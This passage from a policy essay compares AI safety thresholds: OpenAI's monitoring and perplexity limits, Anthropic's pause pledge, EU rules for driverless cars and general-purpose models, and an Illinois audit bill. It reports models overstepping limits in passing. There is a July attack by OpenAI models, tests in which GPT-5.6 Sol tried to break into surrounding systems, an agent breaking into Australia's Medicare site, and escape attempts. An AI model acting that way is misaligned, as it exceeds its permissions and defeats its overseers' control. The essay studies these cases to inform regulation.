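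Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into different pieces. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity on that word is 16. Another model might split the same word into two pieces and give each a probability of 1 in 4. It predicts the word equally well, but its perplexity is 4. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit, such as characters, and a common set of texts.

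He also accepts a more serious weakness, which is that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The transcript-comparison method also failed to predict the jump that came with reasoning models. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

A low perplexity doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. OpenAI therefore wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. This is a sensible first condition because people catch less as models improve. Checking this would still require a test containing known misbehaviour, and developers can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

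### Is capability the right trigger?

Capability is only a proxy for risk. For example, a model anyone can download is more dangerous than the same model behind a monitored service. The framework also acknowledges this, and states that reducing risk doesn't generally require making a model less capable.

The July attack also shows that a company can act too late if it waits until a model reaches the Critical threshold before monitoring runs in which models use tools. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, not Critical. The rules for High models already called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use, but OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

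Safeguards based on capability also burden many people who pose no risk. If one task in 10,000 is part of an attack, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly stops 0.5% of other tasks will stop 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate tasks in every million. Some of those 5,000 will be attempts to find and fix flaws before criminals use them, so excessive caution can make computers less secure.

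These are good reasons to treat a threshold as a rule about evidence rather than a verdict that a model is unsafe. Under that rule, a more capable model needs stronger proof that its safeguards work where people will use it. A developer that can show this for a particular use should be allowed to lift the restrictions on that use, as OpenAI plans to do for defenders.

A more capable model can also be safer at the same task. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the test that led to the July attack and gave the models tempting ways to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the problems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A rule that kept Astra off the market might have left customers using a model that behaved worse.

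This objection is strong, and a rule should take such results into account. But even 100 such tests without an attempt would be consistent with a 3% chance of an attempt on each one. The tests also imitate a failure that OpenAI already knew about, much as KataGo's developer trained it on known rings. The results support giving Astra the kind of work the tests cover, with monitoring, but are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in new situations.

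### Less careful rivals

Strict safeguards take time and money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, and it says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". If cautious companies fall behind, less cautious ones may end up with the most capable models.

Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It now promised to pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics such as Nathan Calvin opposed the change.

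One company's pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing would set the company back, and a company that can rewrite the pledge at that moment hasn't given outsiders much to rely on. A pledge to pause only with a clear lead has a further problem. If two evenly matched companies both make it, neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both did.

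The companies' written policies also didn't reliably predict what they did that year. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days although its framework didn't set out such a pause. Anthropic had weakened its promise, but it still delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and says it decided to do so independently of any safety incident. These short pauses suggest that some caution is possible even in a close race, but they don't show that either company would accept a pause of a year.

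A common rule would deal with the problem better than each company's own promise, because rivals would have to bear the same costs. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's support for mandatory national safety rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI may benefit from such rules if smaller competitors find them expensive. Applying the rules only to highly capable models would reduce that advantage, since few small companies can afford to train them.

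The November proposal would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious if every leading developer joined. But it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, and Altman called it "a high-level idea". Without enforcement, a developer that ignored the limits would gain the same advantage over careful companies as it does now. California and the EU already place some legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

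## European Union law: a human yardstick for cars, none for general-purpose models

Under one EU law, regulators can approve a driverless vehicle if it poses no more risk than human driving. Another law compares general-purpose AI models with each other instead of with humans. A developer has extra duties if its model is about as capable as the best other models, and that developer then decides how much risk is acceptable.

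### Driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable transport services and situations. A risk equal to that of a manually driven vehicle is therefore acceptable, as it is under GAMAB.

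The definition doesn't specify how well the human drives. A later clause directs manufacturers to consider accident records, data on competent and careful driving, and the state of the art, but not how to combine them. Which services count as "comparable" is also open to argument. A driverless minibus could replace a bus route or many car trips. Buses are much safer for their passengers than cars, so the choice of comparison may decide whether the minibus passes.

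A footnote suggests a number, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. That is one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 50 km/h it means one death per 500 million kilometres, but at 25 km/h it means one per 250 million, so a slower vehicle may kill twice as many people for the same distance. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate from its record alone. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years. (The EU's small-series scheme limits each type to 1,500 new registrations a year.)

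The footnote turns the human accident rate into a fixed limit, but the limit is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures. They set their own acceptance criteria and must satisfy an approval authority with their evidence before the vehicle enters service.

Some of the regulation's specific tests demand more than any person could do. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

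*v* ÷ (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the braking rate (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), *ρ* is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time needed to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 50 km/h, the formula gives 1.41 seconds. Elsewhere the regulation allows an approaching driver 1.5 seconds to react, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to the cut-in would crash before touching the brake. This test depends on how quickly a car can stop, so it would still constrain a system that drove better than any human.

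*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but kept the definition of unreasonable risk. It added requirements for self-parking cars, which the European Commission wants to allow in unlimited numbers. At up to 30 km/h, such a car must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path or moving into it, and the approval authority sets the pass marks. This test does not compare the car with a human driver. Such a strict rule is practical in a car park, where a slow car can nearly always stop in time, but no vehicle could meet it on a motorway.

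### Which models bring extra duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, and neither route involves comparing the model with people.

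A common approximation for the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the line. With 15 trillion pieces it takes 9 × 10²⁴ and falls below, though it would probably be only slightly less capable.

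The main advantage of counting operations is that a company knows whether a model will exceed the threshold before training starts, when nobody can test it yet. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed it.

But the same amount of computing produces a more able model every year. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ in two years and would no longer fall under the presumption, despite being just as able. The count also excludes what a model gains from reasoning for longer when someone uses it. Another recital, also in Mishcon de Reya's copy, partly addresses these problems by calling for the figure to be adjusted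 over time and for benchmarks to be added.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models have the opposite worry, that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers (the companies that put models on the market). They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the European Commission to raise the figure, make it easier to contest, or find another way to apply the duties only to the most advanced models.

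Defining danger by comparison with the best models would spare many harmless ones, but a model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after newer models overtake it. Under that definition, its provider's duties would end just because competitors had built better models. The fixed number, though crude, prevents this. Hospitals may have better defences by the time newer models overtake it, but somebody should check that before the duties lapse.

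### How a provider sets its own limit

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. The code's Safety and Security chapter is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only this chapter, and Meta has not signed any of it.

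A signatory decides whether a model is safe enough in five steps:

1. It lists the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that is enough.
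4. It adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk, and the total, is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The provider's past tests have underestimated ability by up to 8 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add 5 points after release. It should then strengthen the safeguards once the model solves 47% of the tasks in testing. The chapter requires the margin to suit the risk but doesn't specify its size.

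The chapter also doesn't say where the 60% should come from. Another provider could choose 80% for an identical model, apply the same margin, and release the model at a score of 65%, when the first provider would hold it back. Both could satisfy the chapter if they justified their choices. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

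The car regulation also lets the manufacturer write its own acceptance criteria. But a car maker has to start from how people drive and convince an authority before anyone rides in the vehicle. A model provider doesn't have to start from human performance and needs no approval. It has to give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 working days later.

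There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Nobody has a well-tested number that the EU could have imposed, and developers know more about their models than officials do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects the code to push companies towards safer practices. A company that writes down its limits before seeing a model's results will find it harder to change them afterwards. It must also tell the AI Office why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning, and the Office sees the report without commercial redactions.

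Still, the code mainly requires a company to set a limit, and a company under pressure to release has reason to choose a lenient one. METR (2025) has published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on this chapter, but cautions that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

Some of the detailed requirements for general-purpose models still compare them with people. Providers must report how test scores compare with human scores, where applicable. They must also look out for certain tendencies, including "lawlessness", which means acting without regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site fits that description well. The human standard is useful for lawlessness because it concerns what the agent is permitted to do and doesn't become easier to meet as the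 agent gets more capable.

Another human measure is likely to become outdated quickly. Providers must protect their models against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Once criminals can use a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, the same budget will buy a much stronger attack. The chapter requires providers to take their models' abilities into account, so a careful provider would plan for a stronger attack than ten people could carry out.

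### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

The chapter requires less work from the provider when a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, which it calls a safe reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier.

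If the model qualifies, the provider can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and the public summary.

This comparison with another AI model is better than most because a new model qualifies for the lighter assessment only if it is no more capable than the other model. Real advances, which are the riskiest releases, still get the full assessment. The rule also saves outside evaluators, who are scarce, from retesting minor variants.

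The chapter's comparison with a reference model has three weak points. First, a model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which assumes that the models of the time were safe enough. Second, risk could creep up, because the conditions don't rule out using each new model as the reference for the next. Third, a quick test on which both models score near the maximum could make a far more capable model look equal to its reference. The chapter asks for a wide safety margin to cover measurement errors, but a provider would do better to use a harder test.

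Under a separate exemption, a provider need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, but not these powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of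 Practice*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

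The summer's break-ins then gave the Commission a harder case. Euronews covered it in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Act largely exempts testing before release, but the code commits both companies to assessing risk during development as well. They also agreed to track near misses, which could include an AI agent's failed escape attempt. The Commission can therefore ask whether they kept those promises, but it can fine them only for breaking the Act.

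By early December, the only enforcement reported was questions. The lack of a fine after four months doesn't mean much, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. Rejecting a provider's acceptance criteria as too lenient would be a better sign than a fine, because it would show that the provider doesn't make the final decision on them. The Office needs enough experts to do this, and the drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

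### Audits for the biggest companies in Illinois

Illinois Senate Bill 315 decides who owes more partly by money. It ties annual independent audits to being a large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. Here is how three invented developers with equally capable models would fare:

| Developer | EU duties for systemic risk | Annual audit in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $10 billion, model trained with 10²⁷ operations | Yes | Yes |
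| Revenue of $20 million, model trained with 10²⁷ operations | Yes | No |
| Revenue of $20 million, model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations | Only if an assessment shows how capable the model is | No |

Revenue is easy to verify, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an audit. A $2 million audit would take at most 0.4% of that revenue. Revenue also roughly tracks how many people use a company's products, and so how far an ordinary fault would spread. Because the test applies to the company, a developer can't avoid the audit by keeping its most dangerous model off the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for sale, but the test would still cover OpenAI because its revenue is far above $500 million.

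The risk of catastrophe depends much less on sales. A start-up with a few dozen customers could have a model that helps someone build a weapon, and a revenue test would exempt it from the audit just when it had the least money to spend on safety. The EU code handles this better because it lets small companies simplify some of their reporting without exempting them. A legislature could use capability to decide which safeguards a model needs and revenue to decide who pays for the audit.

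Audits would also fill a gap in the code, which excuses a provider from outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. But an auditor who checks a company against its own tiers will pass a company that set them too high.
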